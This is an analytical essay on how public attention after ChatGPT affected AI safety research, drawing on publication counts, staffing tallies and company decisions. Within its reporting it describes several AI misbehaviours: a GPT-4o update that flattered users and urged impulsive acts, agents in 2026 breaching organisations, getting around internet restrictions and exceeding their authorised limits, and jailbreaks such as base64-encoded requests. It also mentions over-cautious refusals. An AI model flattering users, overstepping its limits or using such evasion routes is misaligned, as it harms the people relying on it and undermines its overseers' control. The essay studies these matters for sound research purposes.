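One result counts against the idea that public worry about chatbots changed what safety researchers cared about. Silva and Oduro recorded whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in one sentence. General talk of "harmful content" did not count. Such harms appeared in 10.6% of safety abstracts in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts over the whole period. The share barely rose even though safety researchers wrote far more about language models after ChatGPT. Their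 methods also suggest little attention to users. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated scores, around 1% studied human participants, and 0.8% drew on systems already in use.

### Attacks on image classifiers and attacks on chatbots

The change in content may partly result from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. Under their rules, an attack on a narrow image-recognition model is reliability research, while an attack on a language model is safety research. Interpretability counts as safety even when the model studied is a toy. If a researcher spent 2020 finding pictures that fooled image classifiers and 2025 finding prompts that fooled chatbots, only her 2025 work would count as safety research. The share of attack papers would then rise even though she had been doing much the same work in both years.

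There is a good argument for the rule, because fooling a system that can write code or explain chemistry has worse consequences than fooling one that labels photographs. But the rule means that some of the rise from 18% to 60% reflects the arrival of language models in an existing line of research. Another count, covering ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, used similar classes and a closely related language model. It found that adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest safety topic in 2020–22 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023, whereas interpretability lost ground after ChatGPT in the first count. The two counts agree much better on the total number of safety papers, which also jumped in the second count, from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024.

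The total depends even more on where the boundary is drawn. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences for a study of co-authorship, using a broad definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and formal verification. Silva and Oduro compared the labels of the 4,317 papers that appeared in both datasets. Their labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27% of the 1,882 they had called safety. Silva and Oduro classified another 31% of those safety papers as reliability research and 32% as general machine learning, mostly because words such as "safe" and "conservative" have technical meanings unrelated to misaligned AI.

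All 1,882 papers count as safety research under the broad definition, but only about 514 do under the narrow one. The narrow definition is more useful for examining the worry that publicity pulled people away from catastrophic risk. The broad one better represents everyone who might describe their work as safety, and it makes growth after ChatGPT look slower because it starts from a much larger base.

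### Twenty-eight papers about catastrophe

Silva and Oduro found that just 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were on the topics most closely tied to catastrophe. Fourteen were about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, and eleven were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Two were about control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be untrustworthy, and one was about biological risk. Silva and Oduro were surprised to find so few, given how prominently the field cites catastrophe when it justifies its work to the public.

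This is the most striking number in the study, but it does not show a decline. The conferences published only 160 safety papers of any kind from 2020 to 2022, so catastrophic risk cannot have had a large presence there for ChatGPT to displace. All 28 papers also fall within the category that grew most, which covers attacking, defending and constraining models. Anyone who treats that growth as growth in research on rude chatbots is counting work on scheming and dangerous capabilities as part of the distraction.

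The number is also probably too low, because each paper was sorted under one main topic. A study that looked inside a model for signs of deception would usually count as interpretability, and one that tried to extract weapons instructions would count as red-teaming. The 28 papers also exclude the 113 on scalable oversight, a topic popular with people worried about catastrophe. Small changes in sorting can change the number a lot. In the count of three machine-learning conferences, 101 of 2,328 papers (4.3%) were on the same four topics, although that figure includes some papers from 2026.

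Silva and Oduro also left out work published outside the conferences' main programmes, including workshop papers, journal articles, preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and company reports. This excluded the special tracks that some conferences run for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities could appear alongside tests of ordinary chatbot faults. Researchers who think severe risks are close have good reason not to wait months for reviewers. Many publish on their own websites or on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety work.

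The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is based on a search through every alignment paper on the preprint site arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum that year. Its website lists 13 papers from 2025 on evaluating whether AI can act autonomously over long tasks and 6 on evaluating knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on dangerous capabilities in six years of conferences, compared with these 19 in a single year. The numbers are rough, because the review's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the topics, and some of these papers may have reached conferences later. Still, the conference record evidently misses a good deal of research on catastrophic risk. It probably misses much less of the research on jailbreaks, which suits a conference paper well, so it would make the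 balance look more tilted toward chatbots than it was.

### What other surveys found

Other surveys of the literature seem to contradict Silva and Oduro on how fast safety research grew and what it consisted of. Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys count different things.

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on the limitations of large language models. It drew on almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, most of them arXiv preprints and the rest from language-processing conferences and ICLR. A language model rated how much each potentially relevant paper discussed limitations, and the researchers sorted the 14,648 papers that discussed them in depth into topics. The mix of topics in the conference papers hardly changed. Reasoning errors remained the most common subject, and only difficulty with long texts rose significantly in share.

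The arXiv preprints changed more. Security risks, which include jailbreaks, rose from about 9% to 11% of the papers on limitations, and problems with alignment reached about 18% by 2025. Bias and fairness fell from a peak near 25% to about 13%. Bias and jailbreaks are both chatbot faults, so a general increase in attention to chatbot misbehaviour doesn't explain why one rose while the other fell. The fall in bias is also less certain than these figures suggest, because the researchers grouped the papers by two methods and the decline was significant under only one.

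Kostikova and colleagues found that topic shares fluctuated until the second quarter of 2023 and then settled, which they connect with ChatGPT and the models that followed. A simpler explanation is that there were too few papers before then for the shares to be steady. Until that quarter, most topics had fewer than 25 conference papers and fewer than 100 preprints.

Their most useful finding on the question of distortion is how much the whole field grew. The number of papers on language models multiplied, and the share discussing the models' limitations rose from about a tenth in early 2022 to about a third by 2025. Security's rise from 9% to 11% is small by comparison. Research on jailbreaks expanded enormously, but so did research on models' failures of logic, which caused little public alarm.

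*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on making AI safe, nearly all of them peer-reviewed. The search for papers ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so few of them could have been responses to ChatGPT. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest of the eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which included the theoretical papers on superintelligence and on machines that resist being switched off.

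Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh present this as a reason to stop identifying safety with existential risk. It also makes it harder to claim that ChatGPT diverted a field devoted to catastrophe, because catastrophe was already a small topic in peer-reviewed research before it drew public attention. But their search terms included "robust", which brings in much ordinary engineering that Silva and Oduro would call reliability, and their search did not cover the forums where people worried about extinction did much of their writing. Those people may have formed a separate field that publicity could still have diverted, and peer-reviewed papers are the wrong place to look for it.

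*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which argues that researchers neglect the risk of people losing skills to AI or becoming addicted to it, reports the slowest growth. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences for words connected with safety. They found about 600 matching papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Silva and Oduro put the share at 0.7% for 2021 and 2022 combined.

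The gap is so large because of the search terms. Chalkidis and Søgaard's list includes "risk", "harm", "fairness" and "factual", so it covers most of AI ethics and all the work on whether models state facts correctly. "Risk" is also a standard term in statistics for a model's expected error. The researchers say they narrowed the terms to avoid false matches, had too many papers to check by hand, and cared more about trends than exact numbers. Since much of what they counted was already common in 2022, a surge in narrow safety research would raise their total only modestly. The largest topics they found were false information and discrimination. Malicious use and violent, sexual or illegal content were much less common.

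### Publicity or language models

None of these surveys has a control group, such as a comparable field that got the new models without the publicity, and the dates don't help much in separating the two effects. ICLR and AAAI closed submissions for their 2023 meetings before ChatGPT came out, and ICML and ACL closed theirs within two months afterwards. The 2024 meetings were the first at which nearly every author could have reacted to ChatGPT, so the jump from 160 to 580 safety papers comes when its effect should appear. But an effect of better models, or of easier access to them, would appear in the same year, because GPT-4 was out by the time those authors submitted, as were Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run, retrain and inspect on their own computers.

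The growth of generative AI research in general offers a rough substitute for a control group. The conferences that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched had about 900 generative AI papers in 2022 and about 9,000 in 2025. Silva and Oduro counted an average of 63 safety papers a year in 2021 and 2022. If safety research had also grown tenfold, they would have counted about 630 papers in 2025, but they counted 1,282.

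On this estimate, the boom in generative AI accounts for about half of the safety papers of 2025, and factors specific to safety account for the rest. Those factors could include publicity, new evidence of danger, grants, and the greater interest of attacking a much better chatbot. The estimate is crude because the two counts cover different conferences. It also probably overstates how much more safety grew than generative AI, because it compares safety's average over two years with generative AI's figure for the later year, when research was already growing. Publicity surely helped cause the boom in generative AI too, so using the boom as a baseline hides part of publicity's effect.

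Public concern in Pew's surveys levelled off after mid-2023, while safety's share of conference papers rose every year, reaching 8.3% at ICLR and ICML in 2026. If publicity started the growth, something else has probably sustained it, such as students trained in the new topics, benchmarks that lead to further papers, or progress in the models.

The topics Chalkidis and Søgaard identify as neglected can also be used to test whether researchers simply followed the headlines. Newspapers have written a great deal about people who become attached to chatbots or lose the habit of thinking for themselves. If researchers had followed that coverage, these subjects should have attracted many papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 papers in 2025. None of the papers they found was about losing skills, and only two, from 2023 and 2025, were about addiction.

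They suggest several reasons. Companies must obey laws on discrimination and illegal content, and want customers to feel comfortable. Universities tend to follow the companies' research agenda. And a violent reply is easier to identify than a loss of skill, which takes months to appear and requires studying people. They say the list rests largely on their own perception, but it fits the finding that about 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores. Publicity seems to produce very few conference papers unless the problem is also easy to measure. Psychologists and designers may be studying these harms in their own journals, though, and much of the press coverage is too recent for slow research to have caught up.

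In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Searches for such links miss some, but most of the growth clearly came from outside the established safety community. This is what one would expect if the new topics attracted newcomers, for whatever reason. The established community's output at these conferences also rose, from 5 papers to 150, so the newcomers did not crowd it out.

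### Counting people

Headcounts can include work that conferences miss. A 2025 tally of organisations known for safety work found the equivalent of about 620 full-time technical researchers, up from its compiler's 2022 estimate of about 300. Policy, governance and advocacy grew faster, from about 100 to nearly 500, so technical researchers fell from three quarters of the field to a little over half. Public attention is more likely to have changed the balance between technical and policy work than the choice between interpretability and jailbreaks, because governments and campaign groups were hiring in response to that attention.

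The 2022 estimate included a projection for 2025. ChatGPT came out too late that year to have influenced it much, so the projection is the closest anyone has come to forecasting how the field would have grown without ChatGPT. It projected 484 technical researchers, and the later count is 28% higher. Part of the difference must come from organisations that the first search missed. Rapid growth had also begun around 2020, well before the publicity.

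Grouped by each organisation's main subject, the 2025 entries include roughly 120 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 80 in the safety of language models, 8 in agent foundations and 210 under miscellaneous. The 100 in evaluations worked at just three organisations: the independent testers METR and Apollo Research, and the British government's AI Security Institute. According to the tally, all three date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. They employed about a sixth of the technical field, and much of their work is testing models for dangerous abilities, a topic that barely appears in conference proceedings.

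Agent foundations lost people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation on the list, had about ten people working on it until 2024, more than all the remaining groups combined. From that year, the tally lists the institute as an advocacy organisation. Public attention could well cause this sort of move from mathematical theory to public campaigning, and counts of conference papers would not have shown it.

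The tally has obvious faults. It lists one organisation twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other, and puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that it counted 10 people in his group when there were about 18, and that it missed many Chinese groups. It also leaves out university researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations, and they seem to have written most of the new conference papers.

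## How AI companies divided their safety work

University researchers seem to have written most of the new conference papers on safety. Unlike universities, the companies that sell chatbots had customers who were now finding faults in their products, which gave them a reason to change their priorities. If public attention shifted anyone's safety work toward chatbot misbehaviour, it should have shifted these companies' work most.

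### Complaints and silence

If a chatbot holds 50 million conversations a day and gives an offensive or false reply in one of every 100,000, it gives 500 bad replies a day. Users post some of them online, a journalist writes about the worst, a business customer asks whether it could happen on its own website, and someone at the company has to answer by the next morning. The remedies take staff time and include training the model to refuse certain requests, running filters that block harmful text (content moderation) and adjusting the model's tone. Users also get annoyed when a model refuses too much, so the company has to keep adjusting it.

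Now suppose the same model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but in almost every year there would be no attack and no complaints, so a manager who assigned staff according to complaints would assign nobody to this risk.

Managers can set up a separate safety team with its own budget, or require certain tests before every release, so that even a risk with no visible effects produces a result someone must read. None of the leading companies publishes how many people work on each kind of safety. The evidence of how far they took such steps once they had a mass audience therefore comes from their papers, their public statements, employees' accounts and a few decisions about releasing or training models.

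### What the companies published

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, using an open research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They searched these by keyword for papers that might concern safety and reliability, then used a language model to confirm 1,178 of them and put each into one of eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

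Research on safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Within the companies, research on alignment and testing grew quickly, while work on ethics and bias declined. Eventually, according to Strauss and colleagues, only academics were paying attention to ethics and bias.

Companies and universities diverged in their work on bias, so the cause is more likely something only the companies had than the publicity that reached both. Strauss and colleagues propose two causes: commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk. A company that publishes evidence of bias in its own product may help someone sue it. A researcher who thinks the model itself is the danger will study it before release and care less about how a hospital or an employer uses it afterwards. The study's findings are consistent with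 either cause, but the preoccupation with existential risk predates ChatGPT and favors work on catastrophic risk.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects, which appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table lists the subjects with the most papers and the one closest to chatbots' manners.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
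|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Errors of fact or code | 28 | 24 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies overall, but nearly seven times as many on misinformation, which newspapers had covered heavily for years. The companies came closest to matching the universities on errors of fact and code, which paying customers notice immediately. The companies seem to have been responding more to customers than to headlines.

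Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering. This counts against the claim that attention turned the companies' research toward content moderation, since a substantial research programme would have produced more papers. But moderation is mostly operational work, done by policy staff and engineers who have no reason to write papers, and publishing the details of a filter helps people get around it. The companies could therefore have had hundreds of employees working on moderation and still published this little.

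The growth in alignment research is just as hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues count everything from making a model helpful and harmless for its users to preventing deception and power-seeking as alignment, so papers on politer refusals and on hidden aims would both have contributed to the growth. The published record is also becoming less complete. Google DeepMind published markedly less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep its findings from competitors.

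### What OpenAI said in public

Companies can change their public language faster than their research. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

| Words | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
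| Alignment | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The totals depend partly on how much OpenAI published, because the researchers did not adjust them for the number or length of articles. Ratios between words avoid this problem. In 2022 OpenAI used "safety" and related words about as often as "alignment". It used them ten times as often as "alignment" in 2023 and seventeen times as often in 2024. As its audience grew from specialists to the general public, it came to prefer the word that more people understood. "Safety" can refer to stopping a chatbot from being rude or to preventing its use in making biological weapons, so we can't tell from this change which the company was working on.

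Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which they call ethics-washing, the use of ethical language instead of real constraints to protect a reputation. They have strong evidence that OpenAI rarely talks about ethics, since only 16 of the 424 articles use the word or a variant of it, most of them once. But they have only weak evidence that OpenAI talks about ethics less than it used to. It used the word at most twice a year before 2022, so there was very little for publicity to displace.

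### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its largest safety commitment at the height of the surge in public attention. On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the statement on extinction risk, it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. It aimed to solve the core technical problems in that time (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

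The team assumed that RLHF works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones, and that they often couldn't do so if the system knew far more than they did. It therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on enormous amounts of computing power. Other AI systems would help people judge its work during training, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods detected them.

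OpenAI said that this work would be in addition to its efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and overreliance. At least on paper, the company responded to ChatGPT's fame by keeping work on the chatbot from displacing its research on extinction, which is the opposite of what the complaints mechanism predicts.

The promise of computing power was aimed at safety researchers as well as the public. A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, traces the team to meetings in the spring of 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been talking about endowing a prize for alignment research but began to favour an in-house team. Leike told the magazine that the promise of computing power was "a pretty effective retention tool". Safety researchers were scarce, and many of them had joined OpenAI because they took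 extinction seriously.

### Rules written around weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy

In the same months, the companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies for handling the dangers of their most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Under these frameworks, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities. If the model reaches a set threshold, the company must put matching safeguards in place before releasing it or, in more serious cases, before developing it further.

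Anthropic's first thresholds concerned help with weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI tracked cyberattacks, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rated each category from low to critical. Rude or biased replies would not have crossed any of these thresholds, however many there were. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the category closest to ordinary conversation, from the list to handle it under other policies.

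Rare risks draw few complaints, and the frameworks address this directly by requiring tests, which yield results whether or not anyone has complained. Public attention probably helped to produce the frameworks. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit, and it would be unlikely to have held a summit on a subject that voters had never heard of. But the people who wrote the frameworks had worried about these dangers for years, so attention better explains when the frameworks appeared than what they covered.

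### The end of Superalignment

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. In that time it ran a grants programme and published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Leike announced on 17 May 2024 that he was resigning, days after Sutskever said he was leaving, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

The two leaders gave different accounts of their departures. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then regretted it, said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes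 struggled to get computing power for crucial research.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. When it asked for extra chips between the quarterly budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Five of the six said the problem worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the influence of Sutskever, who never returned to work. One disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

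Four people told the *New Yorker* that the team actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher added that most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The figure is below 20% partly because the two percentages measure different things. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it held in July 2023, spread over four years, which could mean 5% of that computing power each year. If the company's total had since doubled, the same amount would be only 2.5% of the new total. Kahn found that OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and one source said that most of the promised power could have come in the fourth year.

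This generous reading is hard to accept as a full defence. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic, according to the passage thezvi quotes. An executive who thought the computing power was due later would have said so. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

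Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing an approach that put more emphasis on rigorously testing the models the company was developing, and less on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for moving the team's researchers into the wider research division, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. A harsher commentary in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

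*Lawfare*'s conclusion is slightly overstated, because OpenAI was still testing new frontier models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons a year later. But it did give up a protected budget for work on systems that did not exist yet. That was a shift away from the longest-term risk, and it fits Strauss and colleagues' finding that testing grew. Tech Brew reported that Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He said that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones.

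In these accounts, OpenAI put products ahead of the team's work, and the team's strongest advocate lost a power struggle. None of them describes OpenAI moving the team's people or chips to content moderation. Public attention contributed to OpenAI's focus on products, because ChatGPT's popularity created the demand for chips. But this was commercial pressure from customers, and it would have existed even without news coverage of AI's dangers.

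### A chatbot that flattered its users

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI's tests for chatbot behaviour were among its worst, which is evidence against the idea that mass attention had made the company good mainly at managing chatbot behaviour.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes how, over the next few days, users posted many examples on social media of the chatbot praising them absurdly. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could endanger their mental health. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

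OpenAI said that when it trained the update, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several it already used to score the model's replies. People sometimes reward agreement, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery. OpenAI thinks this change and others, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

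The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The release process had no test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

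OpenAI said the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It also tested how models answered questions about suicide and health, and checked frontier models for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. After two and a half years of worldwide attention to ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it was tracking.

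Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that its model was not following the company's goals. The gap was avoidable, since Anthropic researchers had already examined flattery in several papers listed by Strauss and colleagues. One found that both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes favour a convincing, agreeable answer over a correct one.

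Adler doubted that adding a test would be enough. He told Goldman that a company might try to teach a model not to flatter people but end up teaching it only to avoid flattery they would notice. Safety researchers fear the same result when they train a much more capable system not to deceive its supervisors. On this view, sycophancy was a small example of a serious alignment problem, and OpenAI would have learned from treating it that way.

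The episode also shows that users may not complain about a fault that pleases them. Users liked mild flattery, so it raised the update's scores on the measures OpenAI used to learn what they wanted. They objected only when the flattery became ridiculous, and the company then acted within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a launch. Public attention did redirect safety work toward chatbot misbehaviour in this case, but the change looks like a correction, because the company had neglected a fault that could hurt people who relied on the chatbot for personal advice.

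### Decisions in 2026

By 2026 the companies' most difficult safety decisions concerned AI agents that could break into computer systems or evade restrictions. The first was Anthropic's. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, was newly structured around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported.

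Competition explains this change better than public attention, an internal test or an incident does. Public concern did not prevent the change. In Pew's surveys, Americans were as worried about AI in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023, when Anthropic was preparing the original policy.

Anthropic still stopped some work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Incidents prompted the pause, which came after the company had weakened its written commitment to pause.

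OpenAI's first pause also followed an incident. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning used to train its latest models for deployment, after discovering that its agents had probably carried out the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company's own assessments also contributed to the pause. On 7 August it had said it could not rule out that Astra, its unreleased flagship model, would reach "critical", the highest danger level in its framework. Public attention is harder to exclude as a cause here than in Anthropic's case, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

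In September OpenAI went further and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Press accounts differ on the trigger. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dated it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connected the pause with earlier incidents over the summer. In both accounts OpenAI was responding to something its agents had done. If the first account is right, the event had hurt nobody and drawn no public complaint, so a company guided by complaints would have missed the warning.

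Internal tests seem to have led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released a flattering model in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, because users liked it, but in September 2026 it gave up a flagship release that few customers had seen. It also had more to lose by then, since a senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach earlier that month and another escape would have been front-page news. Publicity may have made OpenAI readier to act on the test results, but the company had found the problem, an agent exceeding its authority, through its own tests rather than from users' screenshots.

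## How alignment came to be associated with inoffensive chatbots

Far more people have had ChatGPT refuse a request than have read a frontier safety framework. In December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release, Paul Christiano warned that if companies trained extremely cautious systems and presented them as alignment's main successes, annoyed users might decide that alignment meant making AI inoffensive, and oppose it. Because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%, he thought that "a vague public conflation between AI alignment and corporate policies" could do a lot of harm.

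### Controlling a model and choosing what it says

For Christiano, alignment meant getting a system to do what its developers want, whether or not they want the right things. A company with perfect control of its model would still have to decide whether the model should write sexual stories or give opinions on current events. Companies could choose differently, customers could pick the product they liked, and legislators could restrict particular uses. Christiano had views on these choices but did not think promoting them was his job as an alignment researcher. His one exception was that he would campaign against building or releasing any system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

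Users can't easily apply this distinction because they see only the refusal. Suppose a chatbot won't write a joke about a politician. If the company wanted it to refuse, the model is under control and the user's real complaint is about company policy. If the company would have been happy with the joke, but training on other refusals had made the model too cautious, the refusal is a small alignment failure. The user will probably blame the company's politics in either case.

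Some commenters on Christiano's post thought the backlash had already begun. One pointed to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator whose maker, Stability AI, had removed sexual images from the training data. Users were angry, partly because the new version seemed worse at drawing people, and the commenter knew of someone who had bought a powerful computer to retrain the model. One company's caution could therefore lead other people to build less cautious models.

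Another commenter expected a backlash only if a few large companies controlled AI and all of them were too cautious for many users. The commenter argued that people would then have good reason to fear concentrated power, and that it would be fair to direct some of that fear at alignment. Someone else said that AI developers did not share his values, so an AI aligned with the developers would definitely not do what he wanted, while an unaligned one might.

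These two objections start from Christiano's definition and concern who will have the control, so they do not depend on any confusion. Christiano replied that people regularly make products for customers who don't share their values. He said that anyone who disliked how AI empowered their political opponents would do better to oppose AI development than to hope that nobody could control it. But he doubted that a wide choice of products would prevent a backlash, because people get upset about things that don't affect their own lives.

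Another commenter, on a website where nearly everyone worried about extinction, asked whether anyone still cared about it or whether alignment was now about making ChatGPT express the correct politics. Christiano answered that most alignment researchers cared more about long-term risks, and that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness had each mattered more than political correctness. He knew the training method as well as anyone, but he had left OpenAI in 2021 and gave no figures. One reader suggested that OpenAI prominently tell users that raters chosen by the company had shaped ChatGPT's answers, so that annoyed users would blame OpenAI rather than the idea of steering a model.

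### Too much control or too little

The political complaints soon became specific. *Elon Musk looking to develop a non-woke AI rival to counter ChatGPT*, an article by Wakerell-Cruz for a conservative outlet, recounts that ChatGPT refused the writer Alex Epstein's request to argue for fossil fuels. The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* describes a tweet by a journalist at the conservative Washington Free Beacon. ChatGPT had told him that it was never morally permissible to utter a racial slur, even to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb. People shared these examples because they were striking, so the examples are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT was biased, but they made the complaint easy to understand.

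Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, made the complaint famous. On 16 December 2022 he tweeted: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" (Fortune, 2023). In February 2023 The Information reported that he was recruiting researchers for a laboratory to build an alternative to ChatGPT, after months of criticising the safeguards that stopped it from producing offensive text. Around the same time his associate David Sacks, whom Donald Trump later made his White House adviser on AI, attacked what he called OpenAI's "safety layer". The unsigned article *Elon Musk Allegedly Forming New AI Venture To Take On ‘Woke’ ChatGPT* quotes Sacks comparing it with Twitter's trust and safety department, whose staff had decided which posts to remove. People who accepted the comparison would see AI safety as automated content moderation.

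In December 2022, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, argued that OpenAI had too little control over ChatGPT. He wrote that whenever a company released a chatbot, it tried to stop the chatbot from saying anything offensive, journalists tricked it into saying something racist, and the company withdrew it or promised to do better. In his view, OpenAI had worked remarkably hard to prevent this, using RLHF, and had still failed. Users could get instructions for hot-wiring a car by writing the request in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and numbers. Alexander argued that even people who didn't care about racist chatbots or stolen cars should worry that the world's leading AI companies could not control their AIs.

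Alexander doubted that more RLHF would solve the problem. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained a story-writing model to avoid violence, and it took about 6,000 examples of failure to halve the model's failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If every halving took 6,000 examples, reducing failures from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 100,000 would take ten halvings, or 60,000 examples, and the rate would still not be zero. That might be good enough for a chatbot, but not for a system that could cause a disaster by failing once.

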